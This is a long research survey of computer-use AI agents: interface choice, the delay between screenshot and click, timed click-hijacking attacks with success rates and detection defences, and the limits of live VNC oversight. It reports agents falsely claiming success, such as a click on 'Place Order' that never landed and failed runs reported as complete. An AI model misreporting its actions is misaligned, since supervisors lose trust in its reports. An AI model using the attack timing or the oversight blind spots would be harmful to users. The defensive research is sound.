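*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that compared screen agents with command agents on 440 tasks in 18 programs, including Chrome, the LibreOffice office suite and Audacity, a sound editor. Both kinds of agent received the same instructions and starting point, and the same automatic checks graded their results. The screen agents could use only screenshots, the mouse and the keyboard. The command agents had to use CLI-Anything, a library of ready-made commands for each program, and weren't allowed to edit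 the files directly.

| Model | Passed, screen | Passed, commands | Average time, screen | Average time, commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 456 s | 254 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 346 s | 249 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 245 s | 209 s |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% | not tested | 188 s |
| GPT-5.5, repaired commands | not tested | 69.3% | not tested | 163 s |

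All three models that the researchers tested with both the screen and commands passed about twice as many tasks, or more, with the screen. The harness may explain some of this difference. The command agents ran inside Codex and Claude Code, the companies' own coding tools, and changing the harness can change a score a lot. On OSWorld, Aggarwal and colleagues found that Codex raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 61.8% to 75.6% at one reasoning setting and lowered it from 75.6% to 67.6% at another.

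The main problem, though, was the command library. Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failures of the best command agent and traced 93.8% of them to commands that were missing or didn't work as described. The original library could satisfy only 37.6% of the checks used in grading. In one task, the agent had to add four chapter labels to an audiobook in Audacity. Screen agents did this through the program's menus, but every command agent failed because the library couldn't reliably create the labels.

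The researchers then had an AI model repair the library, and the pass rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. They treat 69.3% as an upper limit rather than a fair result, because the repairs used the same checks that graded the tasks. That figure is also only loosely comparable to the screen agents' 59.1%, because the researchers didn't run GPT-5.5 through the screen.

Screen agents failed differently. In 61.3% of the sampled failures, they got the sequence wrong, such as by skipping a confirmation or stopping too early. In the rest, they couldn't find the right control. None of them managed to draw a four-page diagram. Those whose attempts the researchers describe ran out of steps with most of the pages unfinished, while the command agents created the pages and shapes directly.

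Step-by-step instructions for 176 tasks cut GPT-5.4's completion time from 397 seconds to 315 but barely changed its pass rate, which rose from 59.7% to 60.2%. Even with the instructions, the agent still had to find each control on the screen and keep track of what it had already done.

The third comparison removed the problem of missing commands. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) entered one agent in four computer-vision competitions and wrote the software it used in each. They ran a sample of the tasks twice with the same model, once through a screen with buttons and once through text commands that performed the same operations. The scores are out of 100, on each competition's own measure.

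| Task | Text commands | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Move through a 3D building to a place described in words | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Find a place by asking a guide for directions | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| Mark the part of a 3D scan to use, such as a drawer handle | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Mark the objects in a video that match a description | 95.8 | 94.6 |

The two were never more than four points apart, and each scored higher twice. These aren't office tasks, and the researchers designed the screens for an agent, so an old accounting package would probably be harder. They also set out to argue that screen-based agents can do almost anything. Even so, the result is consistent with the earlier study's result for the repaired library. The choice of interface makes little difference to success when both offer the same operations. Otherwise, agents do better with the one that offers more, which for most existing software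 is the screen, because the developers had to put everything there for human users.

#### Speed, cost and long tasks

Structured access is usually faster. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025) explains that an agent with the right function can often do in one call what takes a screen agent a series of menus, clicks and typed entries. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, all three models tested with both interfaces took 15% to 44% less time with commands. Some of that difference may come from agents giving up early, since these agents failed three-quarters of their tasks. The run with repaired commands is better evidence because it was the fastest and passed the most tasks.

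A screenshot uses over a thousand tokens even if only one word has changed. A full page of HTML can use far more, while a short, well-labelled accessibility tree uses few. In an example from *Building Browser Agents*, the "Total Weight" field takes over 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines in the accessibility tree. The screenshot-only agent in *WARC-Bench* used significantly fewer tokens and steps than the other computer-use agents it was tested against.

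Agents that work only through the screen do worst on long tasks. As tasks became more complex in *MCPWorld*, the screen-only agent's success rate fell by 55%, compared with 23% for the agent with only structured tools and 39% for the one with both. Newer models do much better through the screen, but the work takes time and money. On OSWorld 2.0, Aggarwal and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra earned 75% of the available marks, at an average of about 15 minutes and $7.39 per task. For a job of that length, a user can expect a good result more often than not, but would be unwise to send it off without checking it.

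In *MCPWorld*, the agent that could use both the screen and structured tools did best overall, although adding the tools made it less successful on tasks of five to ten steps. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends structured calls wherever they do what the task needs and have proper authorisation, with the screen as a fallback. It also says the same rules and record-keeping should apply to both. For example, a company that requires approval before its agent clicks "Delete" should require the same approval for a script that deletes the file without opening a window.

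## When the screen changes before the agent clicks

An online shop shows a "Place Order" button 140 pixels from the left of the screen and 247 from the top. An agent takes a screenshot, decides to press the button and returns a click at that point a few seconds later. If another window has since appeared over the button, the click goes to that window. Xu (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 in this situation in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*. In all 45 trials the click landed on the wrong window, and the agent consistently reported that it had clicked "Place Order".

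The observation-to-action gap is the time between the screenshot an agent reasons from and the arrival of its action at the computer. Programmers call the fault this gap allows a "time of check to time of use" error, a term from file systems. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard case. A program checks that it can safely open the file with a certain name, then opens whatever file has that name. Between the two steps, someone can give the name to a different file. Operating systems deal with this by letting a program keep a reference to the file itself instead of its name, or by combining the check and the opening into one step that nothing can interrupt.

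Like a file name, a screen coordinate can come to refer to something else before the agent acts on it. VNC's pointer messages can't carry conditions, so the agent can't make a click depend on the target still being there. Microsoft security researchers Jones, Severi and colleagues described this problem early on in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025), observing that agents typically plan from a screenshot and then act without looking again.

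### The condition for a fault

Most changes to a screen do no harm, so a definition has to pick out the ones that matter. Jiang and colleagues write s_c for the state of the page when the agent checks it, s_u for its state when the action arrives, and a for the action. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that the action refers to when the page is in state s. A fault occurs when

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

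In words, the page has changed, and the same action now refers to something different. The second condition excludes changes that don't affect the action. For example, a clock ticking in the corner makes the two states differ, but a click on "Save" still refers to "Save".

Xu gives a narrower definition for clicks. If the agent takes its screenshot at time T_obs and the click arrives at T_act, the gap is

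Δ = T_act − T_obs.

Xu calls this fault a "visual atomicity violation". It occurs when the click point is inside the intended element at the time of observation (T_obs) but inside a different, attacker-controlled element at the time of the click (T_act). An advert that slides under the pointer by chance causes the same misclick, but the definition excludes it because no attacker is involved.

Neither version quite fits a login code that expires while the agent is thinking. The agent types the same code into the same box, and the website rejects it. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) has a simpler test that also covers this case. An action is stale if it was valid on the screen the agent saw but is no longer valid on the screen that receives it.

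### How long the gap lasts

Xu measured the gap on ten OSWorld tasks, which involved managing files, running terminal commands and using a browser. Claude Opus 4.6 controlled a virtual Ubuntu machine. Xu recorded when the harness captured each screenshot from a VNC server and when PyAutoGUI sent the resulting input. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

Ten tasks with one model is a small sample, but other measurements are similar. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports gaps of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds in six agents that operate Android phones. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) puts the usual interval between screenshots at three to five seconds, though a single call to Grok-4 took 80 to 180 seconds.

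Smaller models can be much faster. In *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?*, Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked models to press one of three keys when a prompt appeared on the screen. The median response time was between 567 and 730 milliseconds, so a gap of several seconds isn't inevitable. But the most capable models still tend to be slow. GPT-6 Astra, for example, goes 15 seconds between sets of actions. The later actions in a set are based on an even older picture of the screen.

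Some safety measures lengthen the gap between the screenshot and the action. Qian and colleagues point out that forcing an agent to reason for longer before it acts also gives the screen more time to change. Waiting for a person's approval has the same effect, unless the harness takes a new screenshot afterwards and checks that the approved action still makes sense.

Su and colleagues recorded the screen ten times a second while an agent worked through 100 OSWorld tasks. With MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a large commercial model, the screen changed significantly between the screenshot and the action on 17.4% of steps. But the area around the target changed for only about 1.2% of the actions aimed at a particular spot, and some of those changes would be harmless.

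OSWorld tasks mostly involve programs whose screens don't change until someone uses them. The researchers also ran 49 tasks on web pages that change on their own, such as live dashboards, rotating adverts and simple games. With no check before each action, the target changed for 15.9% of the actions on these pages. The risk depends heavily on the software, so an agent that is dependable in a spreadsheet may not be on a shopping site.

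### Pop-ups, adverts and changing prices

These errors can happen without an attacker. Jiang and colleagues report that an advert on the Forbes home page can load late and cover part of the page after an agent has decided where to click, so that the click opens the advertiser's site. Qian and colleagues give the example of an agent that is about to tap "Send" on a text message when a phone call comes in. The tap answers the call instead, because Android delivers a tap to whatever is at those coordinates.

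Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on five real websites and nine pages they built themselves. They divided the on-screen changes into three types.

| What changes | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription box appears over the link to an article | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 after the agent, whose limit is $600, decides to buy it | 10 of 10 |
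| Validity | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that coped with layout changes all used structured access. They selected an element of the page rather than a position, so the action followed the element if it moved and usually failed if it was gone. Another agent, Midscene, also read the page's structure, but it clicked by coordinates and failed like the agents that used only screenshots.

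Structured access didn't help with the ticket, because the "Buy" button stayed where it was and only the price next to it changed. An agent can get stuck in a loop when a password expires, since it may request a new one, think for too long and miss the deadline again.

The researchers timed the changes on their own pages to fall within the gap, so these results show what can go wrong rather than how often it does. They did not control when the real websites changed. Promotions rotate on the eBay and Amazon home pages, and an agent asked to open one promotion opened the next one instead. Some of the other failures were mild. On Yahoo Finance, an agent failed if it reported a share price that had since moved, a mistake a person reading out a live price could also make.

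In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) isolated the effect of the delay by running the same tasks with and without it. In one task, an agent had to click a balloon drifting across the screen at eight pixels a second. The agent hit the balloon every time if it was paused while the agent was thinking, but missed every time if it kept moving, even though the agent had correctly identified the balloon and met the deadline. In another task, a notice appeared at the top of a form after two seconds and pushed the "Continue" button down. In all 100 trials, the agent clicked where the button had been.

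### Deliberate interference

An attacker can time such a change to fall between the screenshot and the click. Xu assumed that a malicious program was already running on the same desktop with the user's ordinary permissions, and had it interfere one second after each screenshot. The table shows how often the agent's click went to the attacker's window or web address. Each figure is based on 45 trials.

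| Interference | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A window covers the whole screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| A hidden window rises over the button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| An invisible layer covers the web page | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

The covering window works because it leaves the agent nowhere else to click. With Claude, Xu also tried a small banner in the corner and a warning box in the centre of the screen, and neither redirected any clicks. The banner was far from the target. The warning box blocked the agent, which usually reported that it couldn't continue, so the box stopped the task without hijacking it.

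Qwen scored zero against the hidden window because its clicks fell just below the window's edge, not because it showed good judgement. Xu had placed the window where Claude tends to click, and GPT-4o, which aimed about 50 pixels lower, often missed it too. Xu expects that an attacker who moved the window to suit each model would succeed nearly every time. Small differences in aim hardly mattered with the invisible layer, because it covered the whole page.

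These models reasoned correctly from the screenshot they had, so better judgement is unlikely to solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues added a warning about page changes to an agent's instructions, and it made no measurable difference.

### Checking the screen again

The obvious defence is for the harness to look again just before it clicks. Xu's version takes a new screenshot and cancels the click if any of three checks finds a suspicious change:

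- **Around the target.** The harness compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels in the old and new screenshots, using a measure of similarity on which identical images score 1. It cancels below 0.92. Harmless changes scored above 0.97, while the covering window scored 0.632 and the hidden one 0.540.
- **Everywhere else.** It cancels if more than 0.2% of the remaining pixels have changed noticeably. On a screen of 1920 by 1080, that is roughly the area of a square 64 pixels wide.
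- **The list of windows.** It cancels if a new window has a title containing a word such as "alert" or "security".

With Claude, this stopped all 180 attacks that used a visible window, of which 135 used banners, warning boxes or covering windows and 45 used the hidden window. It added less than 0.1 seconds to each action and raised no false alarms in 30 harmless trials. Only the comparison of the whole screen caught the corner banner, and only the comparison around the target caught the hidden window, which was already on the list of windows when the agent took its first screenshot.

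The defence cancelled only one click in 45 against the invisible layer, and only because an unrelated animation changed enough pixels. The old and new screenshots were otherwise identical, so the checks had nothing to find. A person watching through VNC would have had no better chance, since the viewer receives only pixels.

Xu's test for false alarms used a quiet desktop, and the defence did less well on busy pages. When Su and colleagues rebuilt it for their moving web pages, the agent's success rate fell from 39.5% without the check to 33.3% with it. On live dashboards it fell from 70.4% to 51.9%. The check can't distinguish a routine refresh from a change that affects the click, so it cancels good clicks along with bad ones. It was also slower in their OSWorld tests, at 1.4 seconds per checked click. They were comparing it with their own system, and the overall difference of six points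 is not much larger than the variation between runs. But their explanation for the drop is convincing, because a threshold of 0.2% of the screen is very low for a page full of moving charts.

#### Watching the page's structure

Jiang and colleagues check the page's structure instead of its pixels. While the agent is thinking, their program uses the browser's tools to record any element that appears, disappears, or changes text or size. If anything has been recorded when the agent is ready to act, the program cancels the action and alerts the user.

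Jiang and colleagues tested the check on one agent, which had failed on all 14 pages without it. With the check, the agent avoided the error in all ten attempts on each page, and each step took less than 0.05 seconds longer. The check could in principle detect some changes that leave no visible trace, and Xu proposes adding one of this kind. But it can't detect another program's window covering the browser, so a desktop agent would need both kinds of check. Jiang and colleagues also accept that adverts and other routine updates will cause unnecessary interruptions.

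Even this leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the check and the click. An attacker would have to hit that interval without knowing how long the agent will think. If thinking time is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 15 seconds, the best possible chance is the length of the interval divided by the range:

0.13 ÷ (15 − 10) = 0.026, or 2.6%.

Attacks aimed at the interval before the click succeeded two or three times in 1,000 attempts. The risk for one click is small, but a website that many agents visit would get many attempts.

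#### Correcting the click

Cancelling a click is only useful if the agent can then make a better one. The harness usually asks the model to decide again from a new screenshot, but this takes several more seconds, and the screen may change again in that time. Chen and Wang found that restarting the model can make it less accurate. When the balloon moved at two pixels a second, Qwen3.8-27B hit it in all 100 trials by keeping its original click, but missed in all 100 when the harness detected the movement and restarted the model.

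The researchers had more success when they changed only the outdated part of the action. Just before sending the click, their program found the balloon in the latest picture and replaced the coordinates, which took about a thousandth of a second. The agent then hit the balloon every time, even when it was moving at 16 pixels a second. The same method raised success with the displaced "Continue" button from 0% to 100%. However, the program must be told what to look for, and the researchers wrote a separate method for each task. Replacing the coordinates also can't help when the decision itself is out of date, as when a signal to buy shares becomes a signal to sell.

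Su and colleagues use a second, very small model to monitor the screen continuously. It answers fixed questions, such as whether the element the agent is about to click is still there, and it can interrupt the main model's reasoning or cancel an outdated click. On the moving web pages, this raised the success rate from 39.5% to 44.2%. But 21 of the 49 tasks failed in every run with or without the second model, mostly because the agent ran out of time. The main model took about nine seconds per step on those tasks, and the screen often changed faster than that.

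Dong and colleagues have the model prepare responses to events it can foresee while the screen is not changing. When a prompt appears, the model only has to pick a response, which takes about a third of a second. With prompts that stayed on the screen for 650 milliseconds, successes rose from 21 to 33 out of 42 trials.

### The relay's share of the fault

A person using VNC over a slow connection has a version of the same problem. Suppose that the picture takes 100 milliseconds to arrive and a click takes 100 to return. If a box appears over a button just before the person clicks, the click may already be on its way when the box shows up in the viewer. Adding the 250 milliseconds that OpenAI gives for human reaction time, the person is exposed to changes in roughly the last

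100 + 250 + 100 = 450 milliseconds.

Xu's average for Claude is about 14 times as long. The more important difference is that the person keeps watching while deciding. Someone who reads a form for ten seconds before pressing "Submit" sees a warning that appears in the fifth second and is still exposed for less than half a second, whereas an agent that thinks for ten seconds is exposed for all ten. Jiang and colleagues say that people easily notice and avoid such changes. This slightly overstates people's ability, since most have at some point clicked on an advert that appeared under the pointer, but they usually see at once what has happened.

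Most of the agent's delay therefore comes from the model. Even the 140 milliseconds that Universe lost to its internet connection would be only about 2% of a 6.51-second gap. A faster model, or one that kept checking the screen while it reasoned, would shorten the gap far more than a perfect relay would.

When the model is fast enough, the relay's delay starts to matter again. Chen and Wang describe two runs in which an agent had to click a notification before it vanished. In both, the click arrived 400 milliseconds after the picture, which was too late. In one run, the notification vanished after the agent had committed to the click, so delivering the click faster might have helped. In the other, the notification had already vanished when the agent committed, but the latest picture still showed it, so the agent needed more up-to-date pictures.

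The relay is more responsible for what happens when a click is late. Agents that selected elements were also slow, but when their target disappeared, the action usually failed instead of landing on something else. A relay carries only positions, so a late click lands on whatever has replaced the target. The ticket price is different, because an agent that selected the right button still bought at the wrong price. That failure comes from both the delay and an interface that couldn't accept the instruction "buy only if the price is still $600 or less".

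Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could offer such an instruction. The agent would submit an action with a condition, such as the button's identity and position, and the browser would perform the action only if the condition still held. The browser could also briefly freeze a small part of the page while the agent acts. An extension to RFB could add a similar check, with the VNC server ignoring a click unless the pixels around it still matched a patch supplied by the agent. The controlled computer would then perform the check and the click together, but the check, like Xu's defence, would miss a change that left the pixels the same.

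## What a live view shows and what it misses

Suppose an agent is cancelling a duplicate hotel booking while a supervisor watches through VNC. The agent opens a menu, chooses "Cancel booking" and clicks "Yes" in a small confirmation box, and the booking disappears from the list. The supervisor sees the confirmation box only if all of these things happen:

1. The agent's action changes something on the visible part of the screen.
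2. The change lasts until the VNC server next checks the screen.
3. The server sends the change before another one replaces it.
4. The viewer draws it large and clear enough to read.
5. The supervisor is looking.

The last condition may well fail most often, since the developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents in real time. The others depend on how fast the agent works, how the VNC software handles the picture, and whether the agent uses the screen at all.

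### Pauses and bursts

People often describe AI agents as working at machine speed, too fast for anyone to follow. But an agent that uses a large model to choose each step is often slower than a person. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) includes a timeline of one agent, Agent S2, on a single operating-system task. It took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes, which is at least

40 × 60 ÷ 50 = 48 seconds per step.

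Another agent, GTA1, finished the same task in 54 steps but needed almost twice as long. Planning and reflection took up 76% to 96% of Agent S2's time, depending on the program it was using. Today's models are faster, but Claude Opus 4.6 still averaged 6.51 seconds between screenshot and click in Xu's tests. Agents also tend to take more steps than people. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), people averaged about 8 steps per task on a set of test websites, while two agents averaged about 15 and 20.

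Even when an agent is slow on average, its actions can be very quick if the harness runs them in a batch. In the booking example, the supervisor might look at an unchanging page for ten seconds, and then the menu, the confirmation box and the shortened list could all appear within a fraction of a second, leaving the supervisor almost no time to see the step that matters.

Some agents pause much less. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) timed a fairly small model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, on text-only tasks. With a simple method, the model took 0.51 seconds per step. With a method that predicted and scored several possible actions before choosing one, it took 6.72 seconds per step and succeeded more than three times as often. The pauses that make an agent easy to follow are therefore partly time spent making better decisions, which gives developers some reason to keep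 them.

A program runs faster when it doesn't have to consult a model. In *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), language models took about 1 to 166 seconds per move in simple video games, while a conventional search program had a limit of 0.04 seconds. An agent can work at both speeds by writing a script. It may spend half a minute writing the code to download 60 invoices, but the script then opens and saves them as fast as the website allows.

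A watcher also has less time to follow each action when several agents work at once. If ten agents each return a set of actions every 15 seconds, someone watching all ten has a new set to follow every 1.5 seconds on average.

### The chance of catching a brief event

Suppose that the confirmation box is open for 40 milliseconds and the viewer receives ten updates a second, one every 100 milliseconds. If the box is equally likely to open at any point between two updates, the chance that an update catches it is

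40 ÷ 100 = 0.4, or 40%.

If an event is shorter than the interval between updates, the chance that the viewer receives it is its length divided by the interval. If a script opens three dialog boxes at unrelated moments and closes each after 40% of the interval, the chance that the viewer receives all three is 0.4³, or 6.4%.

The interval can be much longer than 100 milliseconds. x11vnc, the server in several of the agent set-ups described earlier, normally waits 20 milliseconds between checks of the screen, according to Debian's manual. After 60 seconds without activity, it waits about 1.5 seconds between checks to save processor time. If an agent pauses for more than a minute and then acts quickly, it may therefore start acting when the server is checking least often.

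| Time between updates or checks | Box open for 40 ms | Box open for 500 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 40% | 100% |
| 621 ms (Taylor and Pasquale's video test with 100 ms of added delay) | 6% | 81% |
| 1.5 s (x11vnc after a minute without activity) | 3% | 33% |

These figures assume regular intervals, which is roughly right when something on the screen is always moving. When the screen is still, the viewer usually has a request waiting at the server, so the server sends the first change after a pause almost at once, if it detects it. The viewer is more likely to miss changes that follow closely, because in the basic protocol the server has to wait for another request before it sends another update. In the booking example, the menu would probably get through, but the confirmation box might not.

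If the viewer receives the box, it keeps the box on screen until the next update arrives. A box that was open for 40 milliseconds may therefore stay visible for 100 milliseconds, although few people could read a sentence in that time.

The viewer can also lose detail. The browser viewer noVNC finishes drawing one update before it reads the next, according to the copy of its source code that Apache distributes with CloudStack, a program for managing cloud servers. This keeps old pictures from queuing up on a slow laptop, but it also means fewer updates. By default, noVNC requests a JPEG quality of 6 on a scale from 0 to 9. It can also shrink the desktop to fit the space on the page, and Modal's *Watch a Browser Use agent drive Chromium over VNC* sets it to do so. A supervisor may then see the whole desktop, but with the amount on an invoice too small to read.

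### Where the agent is pointing

Someone looking over a person's shoulder can see the mouse move towards "Delete" before the click. A second viewer on VNC often doesn't get this warning, because VNC's designers tried to make the pointer feel quick for the person using it.

If the server drew the pointer as part of the screen, the user would see it move only after each movement had reached the server and a new picture had come back. RFB's Cursor pseudo-encoding avoids the delay. Richardson and Levine explain that a viewer requesting it is declaring that it can draw the pointer locally. The server then sends only the pointer's shape, as a small image and a mask that marks which of its pixels are visible. In 32-bit colour, a pointer of 24 by 24 pixels takes four bytes per pixel for the image and three bytes per row for the mask:

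(24 × 24 × 4) + (24 × 3) = 2,376 bytes, plus the usual header.

The viewer needs nothing more until the shape changes, however far the mouse moves.

The x and y fields in a rectangle's header normally give a position on the screen, but in a Cursor rectangle they give the "hotspot", the pixel in the cursor image that marks where a click lands, such as the tip of an arrow. The message has no field for the pointer's location, which a lone user doesn't need because their own mouse sets it. The longer specification from vncdotool includes a two-colour version, X Cursor, that also lacks this field.

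A supervisor who connects a second viewer may not see the agent's pointer, or may see its shape in the wrong place. If the agent's pointer changes from an arrow to a hand over a link, the supervisor's viewer may receive the new shape and draw it at the position of the supervisor's own mouse, perhaps over a blank part of the page.

An extension from TightVNC sends the pointer's position as well as its shape. x11vnc uses it by default for any viewer that supports it, but the copy of noVNC in CloudStack handles only the shape. noVNC has a setting that shows a dot when the server sends an invisible pointer, but the dot marks the watcher's mouse, not the agent's. A more useful remedy is x11vnc's "-nocursorshape" option, which makes the server draw the pointer into the picture, where everyone can see it. The pointer then lags a little, which would annoy someone using the desktop but hardly matters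 to someone watching.

That option helps only if the agent moves the desktop's real pointer, as the agent in Anthropic's first demonstration did. Even then, the harness can jump the pointer straight to its target and click immediately. The watcher may then see where the click landed, but without the warning that a person's slower movement would give.

Other agents click without moving the pointer. Browser Use, the library in Modal's example, can send a click to the web page through the browser's own controls. The page responds as it would to a mouse, but the desktop's pointer stays where it was. A supervisor might see the pointer resting on "Keep booking" when the agent presses "Cancel booking". Unless the developer adds a marker to the page, the supervisor can only infer the click from how the page responds.

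OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) announced in April that Codex, originally a programming agent, could use the programs on a Mac "with its own cursor" while the user worked in other programs. According to MacStories' *OpenAI's New Codex App Has the Best 'Computer Use' Feature*, the cursor takes its colour from the user's wallpaper, follows playful paths across the screen and wiggles while the model is thinking. Codex mainly reads the accessibility tree, so much of this seems to be for the user's benefit. The paths don't record anything the agent needed to do, but the wiggle is useful because a thinking agent and a crashed one look the same on an ordinary VNC screen.

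A live view can lack a pointer because the developer sends clicks straight to the page, in which case the developer can draw a substitute. If the agent moves the real pointer but the view doesn't show it, this is more often an unintended result of the particular combination of VNC server and viewer.

### Work that doesn't appear on the screen

These losses all concern actions that change the visible screen, but an agent can also do a great deal without changing it. OpenAI's announcement, for example, describes Codex using terminals, connecting to other computers through SSH (a standard way to run commands on a remote machine) and working through more than 90 new plugins. The table shows what a person viewing the entire screen could expect to see of each kind of work.

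| Kind of work | What appears on the screen | What doesn't appear |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | Text, if a terminal window is open; otherwise only changes to files or programs already on view | Commands run in the background, and most of the files they alter |
| Scripts in a web page | Changes to the visible part of the page | Data the script reads, and requests that leave the page looking the same |
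| Programming interfaces and plugins | Usually nothing, unless a window showing the affected item refreshes | The request, the reply and any error |
| Programs in background windows | Whatever other windows don't cover | Everything behind another window or in a minimised one |
| Several agents on one desktop | Their visible windows | Which agent caused which change, unless each has its own marker |

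An agent that cancels a hotel booking through the booking company's API might finish while the live view shows an empty desktop. If the supervisor has the list of bookings open, one line may disappear with no visible cause. When the agent runs a command over SSH, the command changes a different computer, and a view of the first computer can show at most the text in its terminal.

Agents that seem to work through the screen often also use these other routes. According to MacStories, most computer-use products combine screen recordings with shell commands that run AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling Mac programs. The reviewer asked Codex and Perplexity's Personal Computer to play an album. Codex opened it with its drawn cursor, which made it the easier agent to watch, and started the music. Perplexity's agent stopped before pressing "Play" because its AppleScript controls couldn't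 do it.

A drawn cursor is of limited use when other windows cover the agent's work, as the same review shows. The reviewer had Codex read Slack channels, a social media feed and a news reader at the same time, and it scrolled and clicked through all three in the background while the reviewer dealt with email. Codex doesn't bring these programs to the front, so a full-screen view would show the email program and whatever it left uncovered. The user can carry on working, but supervising the agent would require a separate view of each window.

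Modal's example starts a new sandbox for every task, so a person with five agents has five desktops to watch. Four 1920-by-1080 desktops fit on one monitor of that size only at half their width and height, which shrinks letters 14 pixels tall to 7. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes how 14 people monitored several coding agents at once. Ten arranged their screens to check every agent at a glance, while the other four gave each agent a full screen and switched between them. Five of the ten kept two to four sessions side by side on their main screen, in windows so small that they could easily miss fine detail. With either arrangement, turning away even briefly often meant missing an update.

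A person watching an agent act may still not see some of the consequences. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that do office and other professional work, points out that a task may depend on objects that the interface doesn't show. Deleting a shared folder looks the same whether nobody uses it or 200 colleagues have documents that link to it.

### Helping the watcher follow the agent

The harness can supply much of what the VNC picture lacks, because the agent's requests pass through it. It receives the location of each click before the click happens, so it could mark the target for the person watching. Su and colleagues already do this for their second, smaller model, drawing a red circle around the intended click on the current picture so that the model can check whether something new covers the target. They tested the circle with a model, but a person could make the same check if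 the circle stayed on the screen for a second or two before the click.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a related idea with people by comparing two versions of an interface. One showed an agent's screenshots and written steps, with a magnifying glass. The other added linked highlights to the images and text, a summary, the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Neither version had a live browser, so the experiment tested how well people could check finished work and did not test whether highlights would help them stop a mistake in progress.

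Slowed playback would let a supervisor follow short bursts of actions. If an agent completes six actions in half a second, the live view could show each resulting screen for one second. The replay would catch up if the agent then thought for 15 seconds, but it would soon fall far behind a script that handles 60 invoices. The harness would have to save a screenshot after every action, because a recording of the VNC traffic contains only the updates the server sent and may miss some screens. These screenshots wouldn't add to token costs, since the model doesn't need to see them. But by the time a replay shows a cancellation, it has already happened. To give the supervisor a chance to prevent it, the harness would have to slow down the agent itself.

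A list of actions beside the picture is the only one of these remedies that covers off-screen work. The harness can add a line for each click, command and plugin request, such as "Clicked 'Cancel booking'" or "Deleted 14 files". For a script, the harness may record only that it started, so the supervisor has to read the code or rely on the script to log its own steps. Long lists are also hard to use. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that products such as GitHub Copilot increasingly show users raw traces, tool use and file changes, but argues that this visibility alone doesn't ensure effective oversight. It recommends that interfaces also let people examine how the agent has interpreted the task, so they can spot a misunderstanding early.

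A live view shows what an agent does but not why. If an agent opens an address book while cancelling a hotel booking, it may be looking for the hotel's phone number, or it may be following an instruction that an attacker planted in a web page. The screen looks the same in both cases. The agent can write an explanation beside the live view, but that explanation may be wrong.

*CURA* (2026), a study of warning systems for desktop agents, found that 64 of 71 failed runs ended with the agent claiming to have completed the task, and none ended with it declaring failure. A supervisor in Modal's example would find such a claim especially hard to check, because the sandbox shuts down when the agent finishes, leaving its final message but no desktop to inspect. An action list is therefore more trustworthy if the harness compiles it from the commands it carried out than if the model writes it. CURA's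 alarm likewise does not use the agent's reports about itself, and estimates the risk of failure from how the run is going. The alarm gave a median warning of 31 steps and could show a supervisor with several agents which screen to look at.

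## Whether people notice an agent's errors

Even when a live view shows an agent's mistake clearly, the person watching still has to recognise it. Most experiments on this give people finished work to check, which lets them go back over any step, but only after the agent has acted. Someone watching live sees each step once, at the agent's pace, but may still be able to prevent the harm.

### Watching while the agent works

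Many people who could watch an agent don't. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers who used programming agents. Most never deliberately read an agent's reasoning while it ran, and the few who looked at the logs only skimmed them. They tended to notice trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Intervening often didn't help. One developer found that an agent seldom recovered after being corrected, and so preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

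The researchers suspect that these developers had little reason to watch their agents because they gave them small, quick tasks and then tested the results. That makes sense for code, which a developer can test and discard before anyone uses it, but less sense for an agent that sends emails or cancels bookings. The evidence is also narrow because it relies on people's accounts of their own habits, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

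The first of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* shows which errors people catch when they can watch an agent live. Twelve employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for supervising a web-browsing agent. It displays the agent's browser live beside a trace of the agent's plan and actions, with screenshots. The user can take over at any point, and the agent must ask before doing anything irreversible.

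Each participant ran three tasks at once: putting a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, listing a website's tuna appetisers in a file, and working out what a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. With every means of oversight available, the person and the agent together got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong. They failed 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

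In the failed pizza task, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant relied on the log, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. A live view is well suited to exposing such an error because it shows the cart itself instead of the agent's account of it.

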